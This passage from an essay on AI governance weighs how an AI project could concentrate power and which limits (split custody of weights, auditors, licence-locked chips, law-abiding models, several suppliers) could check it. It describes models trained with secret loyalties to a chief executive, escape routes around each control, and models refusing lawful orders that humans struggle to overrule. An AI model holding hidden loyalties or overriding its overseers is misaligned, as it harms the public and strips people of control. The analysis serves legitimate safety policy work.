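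AI may also spread slowly. Bullock and colleagues note that organisations often take years to make use of a new technology. In one field trial they cite, a model identified fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. The tax department still responded slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for acting on the warnings. Drago and Laine accept that regulation, unions, high costs and sceptical managers could delay the changes they expect.

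A slow spread of AI would give people more time to notice abuses and impose limits, and it would weaken the case for consolidating control quickly. But the spread could be uneven. A president can order an intelligence agency to adopt AI long before most towns, newspapers and law firms have worked out how to use it. The state would then be ahead of the rest of society in using AI, even if AI was spreading slowly on average.

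Leaving AI to private companies could also produce a power that nobody can limit. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) notes that the leading American companies have stayed within a few months of one another. She expects a lead of that length to matter much more once AI greatly speeds up AI research. If research went ten times faster, a three-month lead would be worth thirty months of progress at the old pace.

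Cotra thinks the leading company might then have AI so far ahead of everyone else's that the police and the army would depend on it for protection. If the company had trained that AI to obey its chief executive, she writes, the government would in effect be run by double agents. Or the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the American military.

Cotra prefers remedies that don't involve a merger. She would require companies to sell any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. A third party would check that they did both. She is wary of trying to keep several companies evenly matched, partly because a closer race leaves less time for safety work. In a comment on her post, a reader called Linch thought it more likely that governments would partly or fully nationalise the companies, and worried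 about the concentration of power this would bring.

A government needs enough capacity to inspect a leading AI company and, if necessary, stop it. But if it takes the company over, whoever runs the government's project will gain the company's lead and would command an army as well.

### Limits built in from the start

Whether early limits on an AI authority last depends on what its leaders would have to do to remove them, and on how many other people could stop those leaders.

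**Divided custody of the weights** would prevent anyone from using the model alone. The project could encrypt the weights and split the key among five custodians so that any three could unlock them. A method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 encodes the key in a quadratic curve and gives each custodian one point on it. Three points determine the curve, so any three custodians can reconstruct the key, while any two learn nothing about it.

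Suppose each of the five custodians has a 20 per cent chance of agreeing to an unlawful request. The chance that at least three agree is about 6 per cent if they decide independently, but 20 per cent if they all owe their jobs to the same president and would decide the same way. Congress, the courts and perhaps allied governments would therefore each need to choose some of the custodians. Three custodians could also block a lawful request in an emergency, so this arrangement carries some of the risk that Hungary's nobles created.

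Dividing the key among custodians protects the weights only while they are encrypted. When the model is running, its weights are decrypted in the computers' memory, and whoever controls the building might copy them or refuse to shut the model down. The project could also use its staff and chips to train a new model and give the custodians no key to it. For divided custody to work, outsiders would also need to control some of the computers or the supply of chips.

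Outside auditors could test models for secret loyalties and read the logs of how officials use them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend audits of this kind, but the methods are still immature. Bullock and colleagues say that researchers have no agreed way to reliably explain a large model's behaviour from what happens inside it, and that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Auditors also depend on the project to let them in, and finding a problem does not give them the power to fix it. If Congress cut off the project's money whenever an audit was late, its leaders would at least have a reason to let the auditors in.

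**An expiry date** on an institution's legal powers constrains it when it needs a renewal to continue, as the NSA did for its phone-records programme in 2015. An AI authority that could fund and defend itself might carry on after its powers lapsed. It would still need renewal if its chips stopped working unless someone outside the authority renewed a licence every few months, although engineers with superhuman AI might eventually bypass the lock.

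**Models that refuse unlawful orders** would replace some of the protection that reluctant soldiers provide. Cotra and Davidson et al. both want AI to follow the law rather than one person's instructions. A model used throughout the government could stop a coup at once by refusing to help, without thousands of people each having to find the courage to refuse.

Much would depend on whose reading of the law the model followed. A model that accepted the view of the NSA's top lawyer in the 1970s would have gone on collecting Americans' telegrams. A president who could rewrite the law would again have an obedient model, which is the weakness of rule by law. A model with its own firm views about the constitution might refuse orders that a court would have upheld, and humans could find it hard to overrule. It seems safest to give the model a narrow list of things it must never do, such as helping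 to detain legislators or cancel an election, and to leave the harder cases to the courts. This protection would disappear if the project's leaders could secretly retrain the model.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also recommend using several independent AI suppliers. If the army, the courts and Congress used AI from different developers, a secret loyalty in one developer's AI would not affect all three, and each system could help check the others. The systems would be less independent if the developers had trained them on similar data or copied one another's methods.

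| Limit | How the project's leaders could escape it | Does it depend on their continued consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Divided custody | Copy a running model or train a new one | Yes, unless outsiders also control computers or chips |
| Outside auditors | Refuse them access | Yes, unless someone else can cut off money |
| Expiry date in law | Ignore it | Yes, once the project can fund and defend itself |
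| Chips that need a licence | Break the lock or make new chips | Much less, while outsiders control the licences |
| Models that refuse | Retrain them | Yes, unless outsiders control retraining |
| Several suppliers | Take over or outmatch the others | No, while the others remain independent and close in ability |

The last limit is the hardest for one group of leaders to remove alone, and it is incompatible with a complete merger of AI development. Letting several companies adapt a central model, as Forethought suggested, would preserve part of this limit, but every company's version would inherit any loyalty hidden in that model. If a government merged the projects anyway, people outside the merged project would need to control the chips or their licences from the first day, because the project might be able to refuse by the time they had reason to ask for that control.
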